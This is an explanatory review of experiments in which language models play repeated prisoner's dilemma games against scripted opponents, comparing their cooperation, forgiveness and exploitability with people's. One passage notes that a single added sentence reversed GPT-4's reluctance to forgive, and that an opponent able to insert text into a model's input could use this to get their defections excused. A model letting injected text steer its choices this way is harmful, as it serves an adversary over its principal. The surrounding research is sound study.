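# How opponent strategy shifts language-model agents' cooperation in repeated games

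## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard opponents and the measures

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting in any single round, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect. Economists, psychologists and biologists have used the game since the 1950s to study how cooperation can arise between self-interested parties. In the last few years, researchers have also replaced one or both players with large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

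In a typical experiment, a program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and the model replies with one move. The program works out the other player's move, adds up the points and sends the next prompt. Often the other player is a fixed strategy, or scripted opponent, which is a few lines of code that follow a rule written in advance. Because the experimenter knows that rule exactly, they can calculate the best possible play and compare the model's moves with it.

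### The one-round game

The usual payoffs are these, with the model's points first in each cell:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Model defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners. In the version in *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, from the manual for Axelrod, a software library of such games, they serve two years each if both stay loyal, but if only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the other serves five years. Each prisoner's payoff is five minus the years served. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) used these payoffs in its baseline experiment, and *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used them in its tournaments.

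Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore earns more points whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Any four payoffs ranked in the same order produce the same dilemma. Researchers usually also require that two rounds of mutual cooperation (6 points each here) earn more than taking turns exploiting each other (5 points each), so that steady cooperation is the best the pair can do.

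### A known last round and a stopping probability

In a repeated game, players can respond to each other's earlier moves. If a player defects in round 3, the opponent may defect in round 4 and later rounds, and that loss can outweigh the two points gained. Whether this threat deters defection depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round 10 there are no later rounds to affect, so defection gives the higher payoff, and Pal and colleagues point out that this holds regardless of what a player believes about the opponent. If both players recognize this, neither can use round 10 to reward or punish what happened in round 9, so both defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to expect the other to reason the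 same way, which the argument for round 10 alone does not. A scripted opponent does not reason. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the other player's last move, so it rewards cooperation until the end of the game. A model that defects against it from round 1 because the end is known is relying on the false premise that its opponent reasons by backward induction.

People follow this chain only part of the way. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pooled five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one. With practice, subjects settled on cooperating conditionally up to some round and defecting from then on, and the first defection slowly moved earlier as they gained experience. In the pooled games of eight and ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose with practice, even though last-round cooperation was close to zero or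 soon fell to low levels in most of the experiments.

In the other common design, the game stops after each round with a fixed probability w, so the players never know that a round is the last. The expected number of rounds is 1/w. A grim trigger opponent cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Cooperating with it throughout earns 3/w in expectation. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 4 + 1/w. The two totals are equal when w is one half, and cooperating earns more when w is smaller.

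*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments on people, gives the general condition. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance that the game continues is at least g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, g is 2/2 = 1, so the minimum chance is again one half.

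Tit-for-tat sets a stricter condition for cooperation, because it forgives a player who returns to cooperating. Defecting once and then cooperating again earns 5 and 0 where steady cooperation would have earned 3 and 3, and the second of those rounds happens only with probability 1 − w. Defecting once is therefore profitable whenever w is above one third. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%. A self-interested player should cooperate with both tit-for-tat and grim trigger at the two lower values, but should open with defection against either at 75%. So a model that cooperates less at 75% is responding correctly to the rules, and the drop is not evidence of hostility.

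People also respond to whether a game's length is random or known in advance. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared the two kinds of game, with the same expected number of rounds, and found more cooperation when the length was random.

### The standard opponents

Some scripted opponents are unreactive: nothing the model does changes their moves.

- Always defect and always cooperate make the same move in every round.
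- A random player cooperates with a fixed probability, usually one half. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, varied that probability from 0 to 1 to produce opponents of different hostility.
- An alternator switches between cooperation and defection, starting with cooperation.
- A single-lapse opponent cooperates in every round except one.

Reactive opponents base their next move on earlier rounds. Four of them use only the previous round, and all four start by cooperating. The table shows each one's next move after every possible outcome of the previous round (C for cooperate, D for defect).

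| Strategy | Both cooperated | It cooperated, the other defected | It defected, the other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | D | C | C |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after a win (a payoff of 5 or 3) and changes it after a loss (1 or 0). Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Each row of the table is a memory-1 strategy, defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These five probabilities are all 0 or 1 in the table, but a model's can fall in between, and some studies ask models for all five directly.

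The larger line-ups include several variants. Suspicious tit-for-tat starts by defecting, then copies the opponent's previous move. Generous tit-for-tat leaves some defections unpunished (10% in Payne and Alloui-Cros's version), which can end the long run of mutual punishment that one accidental defection sets off between two players who copy each other. Gradual answers each defection with as many defections as the opponent has committed so far, then cooperates twice as a peace offer. Payne and Alloui-Cros's prober plays cooperate, defect, cooperate, then switches to tit-for-tat if the opponent tolerated the test defection; otherwise it defects for the rest of the game. They also included a Bayesian player, which keeps a running estimate of whether it faces tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate or always defect, and plays the best reply to the most likely one.

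### What each opponent rewards

In this example, both players know the game will last ten rounds. The scores below are the model's, and those against the random player are expected values.

| Opponent | Model always cooperates | Model always defects | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | Always defect, 10 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | Always defect, 50 |
| Random (50/50) | 15 | 30 | Always defect, 30 |
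| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | Cooperate nine times, then defect, 32 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | Cooperate nine times, then defect, 32 |

In the first three rows, the best reply is to defect in every round because the opponent's moves do not depend on the model's. Cooperating cannot influence later rounds, and it loses the model one or two points each time. The same is true against any opponent that does not react, however friendly or erratic. Against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, defecting from the start earns 18 points less than the best reply, and a wholly selfish player would cooperate for nine rounds.

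How to interpret a move therefore depends on the row. Cooperation with a reactive opponent may be purely self-interested. Sustained cooperation with an unreactive one means either that the model is disposed to cooperate even when that lowers its own payoff, or that it has misread the opponent.

A model that keeps cooperating with an opponent that always defects is not necessarily confused. A player who valued the pair's combined score would do the same, because with these payoffs cooperating always raises that score, even against a defector. Over ten rounds, mutual defection earns the pair 20 points, whereas constant cooperation with a constant defector earns 50, all for the defector. Many experiments rule out this goal in their instructions. Fontana and colleagues told their models to get the highest possible number of points in the long run, and Payne and Alloui-Cros told theirs to maximise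 their total score. Under such instructions, a model that keeps cooperating with a constant defector fails at the task.

A model does not know its opponent's rule at first and has to learn it from play. A model that plays tit-for-tat against a constant defector scores 9, one point below the maximum, so cooperating in round 1 is little evidence of a failure to adapt, while cooperating in round 8 is strong evidence. Always cooperate is harder to interpret, because until somebody defects it looks exactly like tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The model has to defect to find out which one it faces, and the effect on its score depends on the opponent. A test defection in the first round, followed by good play, loses one point against tit-for-tat (31 instead of 32) and 18 against grim trigger. A model that keeps cooperating with an unconditional cooperator may therefore only be cautious. Always defect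 and the random player give cleaner evidence, because the model can identify them without a test defection.

People often fail to play the best reply, even when they know their opponent's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told human subjects that they faced a computer playing grim trigger and explained the strategy precisely. The games ended at random, and the payoffs set the threshold for cooperation at one half, as the standard payoffs do. Only 1% to 3% of subjects, depending on the group, played optimally throughout. Between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after their own defection had triggered permanent punishment, when cooperating could gain them nothing. The same mistake by a model is therefore not enough to distinguish it from people.

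### The measures

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which a player cooperates. Very different strategies can have the same rate. Against an opponent that plays randomly with 50/50 odds, a tit-for-tat player and a player who tosses a coin both cooperate about half the time. Splitting the rate by the opponent's previous move distinguishes them. Tit-for-tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects, while the coin-tosser cooperates 50% of the time after either move.

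Fontana and colleagues added measures from the older literature on strategies. A player is nice in a game if it is not the first to defect. Niceness is all or nothing for each game, so a player can lose the whole score through one stray defection in a hundred rounds. Retaliation is the share of the opponent's unprovoked defections that the player immediately answers by defecting. They also scored troublemaking (how often the player defects without provocation) and emulation (how often it copies the opponent's last move).

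Forgiveness is the most confusing term because it covers two behaviours. It can mean cooperating in the round right after the opponent defects, or resuming cooperation once the opponent has resumed it. Payne and Alloui-Cros use the second sense when they call tit-for-tat forgiving and grim trigger completely unforgiving. Fontana and colleagues' score also draws on the second sense. It compares the defections a player forgives with penalties, which are the occasions when the player kept defecting after the opponent had gone back to cooperating.

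The choice of measure can determine whether two strategies look different. Suppose the opponent defects in round 3 of a ten-round game and cooperates in every other round. Tit-for-tat defects only in round 4, while grim trigger defects from round 4 to the end. Both score zero on cooperation after a defection, because only round 4 directly follows one and both defect in it. In the eight rounds that follow a cooperation by the opponent, tit-for-tat cooperates in all eight and grim trigger in two. A study that reports only cooperation after a defection would therefore make the two strategies look equally unforgiving.

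No single scripted opponent reveals a player's whole strategy. In this example, win-stay, lose-shift makes the same ten moves as grim trigger. Its defection in round 4 earns 5 points, which it counts as a win, so it keeps defecting against an opponent that never retaliates. Only a round of mutual defection would distinguish the two, because grim trigger would then keep defecting while win-stay, lose-shift would return to cooperation. An opponent that always defects produces many such rounds, but it cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger because it never returns to cooperation.

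Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain at a player's expense, compared with what mutual cooperation would have earned. Over ten rounds, mutual cooperation gives each player 30 points. Against a player that always cooperates, a constant defector scores 50 and leaves the victim with 0. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger it scores only 14, and the most any opponent can score against either is 32, by defecting only in the last round. Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift fall between these extremes. Against a constant defector, both alternate between cooperation and defection and finish with 5 points to the defector's 30. The defector gains nothing over mutual cooperation, but its partner loses 25 points, so it matters whether a study reports the exploiter's gain or the victim's loss.

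### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of this vocabulary goes back to two computer tournaments. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) collected decision rules, mainly from experts in game theory, and played them against one another in games of fixed length. Tit-for-tat won among 14 entrants. In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) ran a second tournament with a stopping probability of about 0.35% and 62 entrants who knew the earlier results, and tit-for-tat won again. Because tit-for-tat only copies its opponent, it cannot outscore that opponent in a single match, and it won on its average score over many partners. A different field of entrants can produce a different winner, and Fontana and colleagues note that no strategy beats all others everywhere. Language models' training text includes a large literature praising tit-for-tat, and Payne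 and Alloui-Cros ask whether a model that reciprocates is reasoning about the game or repeating its training text.

### How people play

Human cooperation rates vary with the game's conditions and the players' experience, so there is no single human rate to compare a model with. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, under stopping probabilities of one half or one quarter and three different payoffs for mutual cooperation. First-round cooperation ranged from 10% in the least favourable of the six combinations to 85% in the most favourable. In the students' very first game the range was only 34% to 57%, and the differences between conditions grew with practice. A model that begins every game with no record of earlier games is arguably closer to the students in their first game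 than to the practised players.

A rough threshold can still be calculated for the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. If a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, cooperating is the better bet when the chance of another round is at least 0.60. In the middle of the three payoff conditions of 2011, the threshold was 0.61. Students in that condition cooperated in 61% of first rounds when the chance of another round was three quarters, and in 19% when it was one half. Anyone who claims that a model is nicer than humans needs to specify which of these rates they are using for comparison.

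The closest precedent for people facing a script they know nothing about is a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan. Their subjects knew that the opponent was programmed but not that it played tit-for-tat. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, 19% cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was about one in ten, and 36% when it was about nine in ten.

The survey also compiles 17 experimental conditions in which researchers either estimated people's strategies from their choices or asked for them directly. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority of strategies in 15 of the 17. Always cooperate was rare in nearly all of them, and win-stay, lose-shift never accounted for a sizeable share, despite its success in computer simulations.

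## Short games against constant opponents and an opponent that defects once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models in ten-round games against opponents that followed one-line rules, so a reader can check the scores by hand. Their small study contains evidence for three quite different descriptions of how language models play. They concluded that GPT-4 was "particularly unforgiving and selfish". Two of the other models never defected, even against an opponent that always did, and the remaining two took advantage of a partner that always cooperated.

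The first version of the study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), covered only OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version covers GPT-4, OpenAI's older text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All five date from 2022 or 2023 and are now outdated. Later models vary by developer. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini models exploited cooperators and punished defectors, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt their scores, and Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation. The one-defection test is still worth understanding because it is the simplest way to check whether a model forgives and its result is easy to misread.

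### Five models and three scripts

The payoffs were these, with the model's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Model defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

These payoffs make cooperation riskier than the standard ones do. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 5 points, compared with 1 point in the standard game. Mutual defection is also less harmful, since it yields five eighths as many points as mutual cooperation, compared with one third in the standard game. A cautious player therefore has more reason to withhold cooperation after the opponent defects.

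The prompt used neutral labels, Option J and Option F, so that words like "defect" could not influence the answer. It listed the points for each combination of choices, the number of rounds and the results of all earlier rounds. It did not set a goal, although it described the points as something each player would "win". The model had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so it always gave its most probable answer. The published defection rates are all multiples of 10%, as one ten-round game per pairing would produce, so each figure probably describes one sequence of moves rather than an average over many games.

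Each model played the four other models, a copy of itself, and three scripts. One script always defected, one always cooperated, and the third defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds. The third script's only defection therefore came before any goodwill had built up. Akata and colleagues used this script to test whether a model would return to cooperation once its partner had, which is what they mean by forgiveness.

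The table gives each model's defection rate and its points against the three scripts. The bottom row shows the best possible result for a player who knew the script in advance.

| | Always defect | Always cooperate | One-time defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0%, 0 points | 0%, 80 points | 0%, 72 points |
| text-davinci-002 | 0%, 0 points | 0%, 80 points | 0%, 72 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 40%, 20 points | 90%, 98 points | 10%, 74 points |
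| Claude 2 | 80%, 40 points | 90%, 98 points | 80%, 88 points |
| GPT-4 | 90%, 45 points | 0%, 80 points | 90%, 90 points |
| Best possible | 100%, 50 points | 100%, 100 points | 100%, 95 points |

GPT-4 played much like grim trigger. It cooperated in all ten rounds with the constant cooperator. Against the other two scripts, it cooperated once, met a defection and defected in all nine remaining rounds. The paper describes this as a permanent shift to defection after one bad experience, but its results for GPT-4 against Claude 2 are an exception. GPT-4 defected in 70% of those rounds and scored 43. In a single ten-round game, this is possible only with one round of mutual cooperation, seven of mutual defection and two in which GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected. GPT-4 must therefore have cooperated at least once after Claude 2 had already defected.

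Claude 2 hardly responded to its opponent. It defected in 80% or 90% of rounds in every pairing, and slightly less often against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator.

text-davinci-003 had the oddest results in the table. It defected in nine of ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated, yet it forgave a partner that defected once. Its 74 points against the one-time defector correspond to cooperating in round 1, defecting once later and cooperating in the other eight rounds. Testing it only against the one-time defector would have made it look forgiving and hidden the fact that it exploits unconditional cooperators.

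Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 scored no points against a constant defector, which scored 100 against each of them. This shows that they can be exploited, but it is not evidence of generosity, because they may have been repeating one answer. Each model gave the same answer in every round against all eight opponents, and did so again in the study's other main game, which does not involve cooperation or defection. Akata and colleagues had already dropped six smaller open models for picking whichever option came first in the prompt more than 95% of the time.

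The paper also says that GPT-4 generally played better than the other agents, which is true when it is compared with their average. But when the published scores are added up over all eight opponents, GPT-4 has 581 points, behind Claude 2 with 631 and the script that always defects with 640. The mix of opponents explains this ranking, because five of the eight (the three scripts, Llama 2 and text-davinci-002) never reacted to anything, so defecting against them carried no penalty.

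### One defection, two possible opponents

Suppose a model cooperates in round 1 and the other player defects. The model has no points and nine rounds left. It could be facing a constant defector, the one-time defector or suspicious tit-for-tat, since all three defect in round 1. Suspicious tit-for-tat will copy the model's last move from now on.

The next table shows a model that defects from round 2 onward, as GPT-4 did, playing against the two opponents that can cooperate again.

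| Round | Model | One-time defector | Model's points | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Model's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 | D | 0 |
| 2 | D | C | 10 | C | 10 |
| 3 | D | C | 10 | D | 5 |
| 4 to 10 | D | C | 70 | D | 35 |
| Total | | | 90 | | 50 |

A model that forgives by cooperating from round 2 onwards earns 72 points against either opponent, because both then cooperate for the rest of the game. Permanent defection earns 18 more points than forgiveness against the one-time defector and 22 fewer against suspicious tit-for-tat. If the two opponents are equally likely, the expected score is 70 points for permanent defection and 72 for forgiveness.

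However, a model does not have to choose a plan for the whole game in round 2. It can defect in rounds 2 and 3 and see how the opponent plays round 3. The one-time defector cooperates in that round even though the model has just defected against it, whereas suspicious tit-for-tat defects in return. A model that kept defecting in the first case and returned to cooperation in the second would score 90 or 63, for an average of 76.5. Against the one-time defector, it would make the same ten moves as a model that never forgives a defection. Their moves differ only when the opponent retaliates, so the script in this experiment cannot show whether a model is unforgiving or has learned that its defections go unpunished.

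This makes it hard to call GPT-4 irrational. From round 2 onwards it played the best reply to its opponent, and its 90 points were 5 short of the maximum. Akata and colleagues acknowledge this and describe continual defection as the equilibrium policy in a game of known length. But that equilibrium means defecting from round 1, and GPT-4 opened with cooperation, so only its later defections fit the equilibrium.

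"Selfish" does not fit well either. A selfish player might cooperate with the constant cooperator for nine rounds but would defect in the tenth, which would have raised GPT-4's score from 80 to 82. GPT-4 cooperated in that round, and it also cooperated in all ten rounds against a copy of itself. In further tests, its behaviour did not change in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue. They suggest that it may be unable to reason backwards from the end of a game. If so, score maximisation is also a poor explanation for its continued defection against the opponent that defects once, and "retaliatory" describes the pattern with fewer assumptions.

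GPT-4 and the one-time defector earned 100 points between them, 90 of them GPT-4's. They would have earned 154 if GPT-4 had forgiven the defection immediately. Someone who cares about joint welfare can reasonably count this against GPT-4, but the model was not told to care about joint welfare, and its scripted partner had no interests to consider.

### Changing the wording and the information

Because the answers were nearly deterministic, repeating a game would have added little, so Akata and colleagues varied the prompt. They shuffled the order of the options, used three pairs of letters as labels and expressed the payoffs in points, dollars or coins. They then measured how often GPT-4 and the one-time defector both cooperated. The defector is scripted to cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, so the rate would be 0.9 if GPT-4 forgave it immediately. The rate was 0.1 or less in all but two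 variants, both of which used coins. The researchers also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and verbal descriptions of the outcomes. They concluded that the reluctance to forgive did not come from any one feature of the prompt. That is fair for most of the variants, but the coin results are a reason for caution, because changing the unit does not change the game and should have had no effect.

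The researchers then asked whether GPT-4 had failed to understand that its partner wanted to cooperate again, or had understood but not acted on it. They told the model that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which earns the maximum of 95 points.

This run shows how GPT-4 acted when it knew the pattern, but not whether it had worked out the pattern for itself in the original game. It does cast doubt on the idea that GPT-4 cooperated with the constant cooperator out of kindness, because it defected from the first round once it knew that its partner would not retaliate. Its cooperation elsewhere may have depended on not knowing how the other player would react. This inference rests on one variant of the prompt, and a single word in the added sentence, such as "defect", might also have pushed the model towards defection.

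Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012) that people forgive more readily when they know that other players sometimes make mistakes. When Akata and colleagues added a similar remark to the prompt, GPT-4 began cooperating again after its opponent's single defection. In the 2023 preprint, it did so from round 3.

Whether this remark improves the model's score depends on the opponent, though its effect on the model's behaviour is usually read as an improvement. Cooperating in round 1, defecting in round 2 and cooperating from round 3 onwards earns 74 points against the one-time defector, 16 fewer than holding a permanent grudge. The same moves earn 66 against suspicious tit-for-tat, 16 more than the grudge. The human experiment used games with no fixed end, in which the gains from forgiving an accident can outweigh the losses over many later rounds. In a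 ten-round game against a partner that never retaliates, the model gives up points by forgiving and gets nothing in return.

The remark also gives the model a good reason to forgive more often, because a defection that may have been an accident is weaker evidence of a partner's intentions than a deliberate one. One sentence of context was enough to reverse GPT-4's reluctance to forgive. A developer who wants forgiving agents could use such a sentence, but so could an opponent who can add text to the model's input and wants their own defections excused.

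### Predicting the partner's move before choosing

Akata and colleagues found their most useful prompt in a different game, the Battle of the Sexes. The two players prefer different options but score only if they pick the same one. The player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often settle into taking turns. The researchers wrote a script that alternated between the options, but GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred and so failed to coordinate with the script.

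GPT-4 could nevertheless predict the alternation. When asked to forecast the script's next move while playing, it was right from round 5 onwards. When it only saw a record of the game between two other players, it was right from round 3. Because GPT-4 was not using these predictions to choose its own moves, the researchers split each turn into two steps. GPT-4 first predicted the other player's move and then used that prediction to choose its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this method, GPT-4 began taking turns from round 5.

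To test whether the method also helps with people, the researchers recruited 195 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes, in random order. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first, for both games. They told participants that they might face a human or an artificial agent, but everyone faced GPT-4. Each point was worth one cent. After each game, participants guessed whether they had played a person.

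The gains came mainly in the Battle of the Sexes, where participants scored an estimated 0.74 points more per round against the predicting version (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15) and matched its choice more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores hardly differed between the versions (estimated difference 0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.51), though mutual cooperation rose slightly (P = 0.01). Participants were also more likely to believe that the predicting version was human.

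Prediction can be expected to help less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the Battle of the Sexes, where a player who correctly predicts the partner's move knows which option to choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prediction can favour cooperation only if the player also considers how the partner will respond in later rounds, which the method does not require. The small rise in mutual cooperation could have come from GPT-4, the participants or both, because the measure counts only rounds in which both cooperated. These games do not show whether prediction made GPT-4 more forgiving, because the researchers could not specify a human partner's reactions beforehand, as they could with a script.

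### GPT-3.5 and the partner that opens with a defection

*The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) includes the suspicious tit-for-tat opponent missing from those experiments. Three 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 played six-round games against four scripted partners, which always defected, always cooperated, played tit-for-tat, or played suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. Mutual cooperation paid 5 dollars each and mutual defection 3 dollars each, while a lone defector got 7 dollars and the partner nothing. The prompt described the partner as a person waiting in the next room and the goal as earning as much money as possible.

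Phelps and Russell were mainly interested in role prompts. They began each game with a line giving the model a role, such as "selfless philanthropist" or "ruthless equities trader", except in a control group, where the line was neutral or blank. The roles were altruistic, cooperative, selfish or competitive. Each of the five groups had three wordings, and the researchers combined every wording with 30 random mixtures of incidental features, such as capital letters, the labels for the moves, the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choices. They treated each of the 450 combinations as one participant. Every participant played each partner three times on each release at two temperatures, for 32,400 games in total. About a tenth of these produced no usable result because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. This design protects against quirks of wording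 far better than a single game per pairing does.

Two partners, always defect and suspicious tit-for-tat, open with a defection. A good player should defect against the first and cooperate with the second. Defecting throughout earns 18 dollars against either partner, while cooperating throughout earns nothing against always defect and 25 dollars against suspicious tit-for-tat. The model can easily tell them apart by cooperating in round 1, because suspicious tit-for-tat then cooperates in round 2 and always defect does not.

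GPT-3.5 did not cooperate significantly more with suspicious tit-for-tat than with a partner that always defected in any of Phelps and Russell's 15 comparisons, which covered each of the five groups on each of the three releases. The partner's opening move made a large difference to the control group. On the June 2023 release, the researchers' estimates imply that this group cooperated roughly 40% of the time with either partner that opened by defecting and roughly two thirds of the time with either partner that opened by cooperating.

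The researchers expected the cooperative roles to cooperate in a sixth of rounds with the constant defector and in half of them with suspicious tit-for-tat. Those are the rates for a tit-for-tat player, so the lack of a difference counts against that description of GPT-3.5. A grim trigger player would treat the two partners alike, as GPT-3.5 did, but would cooperate with each in only one round of six, or 17%. GPT-3.5 cooperated much more often than that, but it gave away money to a partner that would never cooperate in return and withheld cooperation from one that would have returned it. The researchers recorded only how often the model cooperated in each game, so their comparison cannot show in which rounds it went wrong.

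Phelps and Russell describe the cooperative roles as more forgiving of constant defectors than they had expected. They use "forgiving" to mean cooperating with a partner that is still defecting, whereas Akata and colleagues looked at whether agents would cooperate again with a partner that had stopped. For an agent instructed to earn as much as possible, the behaviour Phelps and Russell call forgiving is just exploitable.

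A one-line role description could make this much worse and override most of the opponent's influence on cooperation. On the November 2023 release, the altruistic roles cooperated at least 75% of the time whichever partner they faced. At exactly 75%, a constant defector would earn $36 over six rounds, compared with $30 from mutual cooperation, and the altruist would earn $4.50. The competitive roles on the same release cooperated in well under 40% of rounds, and the partner's strategy had no statistically reliable effect on them.

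The control group behaved much like the cooperative roles, so Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional reciprocity may be the default for GPT models. Their results support only a limited version of that claim. GPT-3.5 cooperated more with partners that opened by cooperating, but over six rounds it did not cooperate more with a partner that defected first and then copied its moves than with one that always defected.

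## Long games against opponents that defect at random

Ten rounds may be too few for a model to identify its opponent's strategy, and constant opponents test only the extremes of cooperation. Fontana and colleagues addressed both problems by having Llama 2 (the 70B chat version), Llama 3 (70B) and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated in each round with a fixed probability α, whatever the model did. The opponent always defects at α = 0, defects about ten times a game at α = 0.9, and always cooperates at α = 1. Each model played 100 games at each value of α.

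The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt named the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", gave the number of rounds as 100, and listed recent rounds with each player's move counts and points over those rounds. The model had to give its move before its reason, so the written reason could not have guided the move.

### Checking that the models understood the prompt

A model may play an odd sequence of moves because it is following an odd strategy or because it has lost track of the game. To rule out the second explanation, Fontana and colleagues wrote comprehension questions about the rules (such as the lowest payoff available in a round), the sequence of play (such as what a player did in round 5), and the current state (such as a player's total points). They asked each model these questions at every round of three 100-round games against an opponent that defected at random half the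 time, covering every earlier round each time.

The models answered most question types correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Llama 2 struggled with the totals when an earlier version of the prompt required it to add them up itself, but became nearly perfect on them once the researchers included them in the prompt. The researchers tuned the prompt on Llama 2 alone, and the other two models also scored very highly with it. Adding an instruction to think step by step, in two common phrasings, did not help.

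These checks make it unlikely that the models simply misread the rules or the log. They don't test whether the models could tell if the opponent's moves depended on their own, which matters most against a random opponent. The models were not asked to predict the next move or describe the opponent's rule. In the study's example prompt, the counts of the opponent's moves cover only the rounds shown, so they give the model a rough estimate of α at best.

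### Llama 2's memory window

To choose how many past rounds to show the model, the researchers tested it against an opponent that always defects. They reasoned that a model that has seen enough of those rounds should defect too.

When the prompt included the whole history, Llama 2 moved to steady defection within about five to ten rounds against an opponent that always defected. Its cooperation then rose again, and after round 50 it cooperated fully. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 learned to defect just as quickly and kept defecting to the end. Because windows of around ten rounds gave the expected result, Fontana and colleagues used a ten-round window in all their other games.

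An agent that cooperates fully with a constant defector for fifty rounds gives up 50 of the 100 points available. Llama 2 appears to adapt to a defector if the game is stopped at round 10, but not if only the last ten rounds are examined. The researchers chose Llama 2's memory window so that it would behave sensibly, and its results in the rest of the study apply to the model with that setting.

They suggest two causes, a preference for positive words such as "cooperate" and difficulty using long prompts, but did not test them separately. The window made no difference to the other two models, so a long history alone does not produce the drift. Llama 3 kept defecting when given the full history, while GPT-3.5 moved towards defection much more slowly and settled at about 20% cooperation.

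Even the first ten rounds conflict with Akata and colleagues' earlier ten-round games, in which Llama 2 70B never defected against a constant defector. Their prompt used neutral letters for the moves, set no goal and gave no totals, so the prompt more likely explains the difference than the model does.

In newer models, a longer history can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds. Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and cooperation stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. The effect was weakest in the prisoner's dilemma, one of the four games. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of that game at every history length from 1 to 80 rounds, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92%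 when it saw two past rounds to 21% when it saw 80, and Mistral-7B's fell from 97% to 85%.

Liu and colleagues then kept the history at 80 rounds in another of their games, the Trust Game, but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, which suggests that the models had been responding to the defections in the log and not to its length. This does not explain Llama 2, whose cooperation rose as its log filled with the opponent's defections. The length of the prompt or the preference for positive words is a more plausible explanation for that rise.

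### Three response curves

Against an opponent that cooperates at random with probability α, cooperating earns an average of 3α points per round and defecting earns 5α + (1 − α), or 1 + 4α. Defecting therefore earns 1 + α more, so the best reply to any such opponent is to defect throughout. This advantage grows with α, from 1 point per round against a constant defector to 2 against a constant cooperator.

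All three models nevertheless cooperated more as α rose, in quite different ways:

- Llama 2 hardly cooperated at all up to α = 0.4, then rose in an S-shaped curve that was steepest between 0.6 and 0.7. Roughly speaking, it tolerated an opponent that defected in less than a third of rounds.
- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds at every α below 1, but in nearly all of them at α = 1.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds when α was below one half. It climbed gradually from there and did not reach full cooperation even with an opponent that always cooperated.

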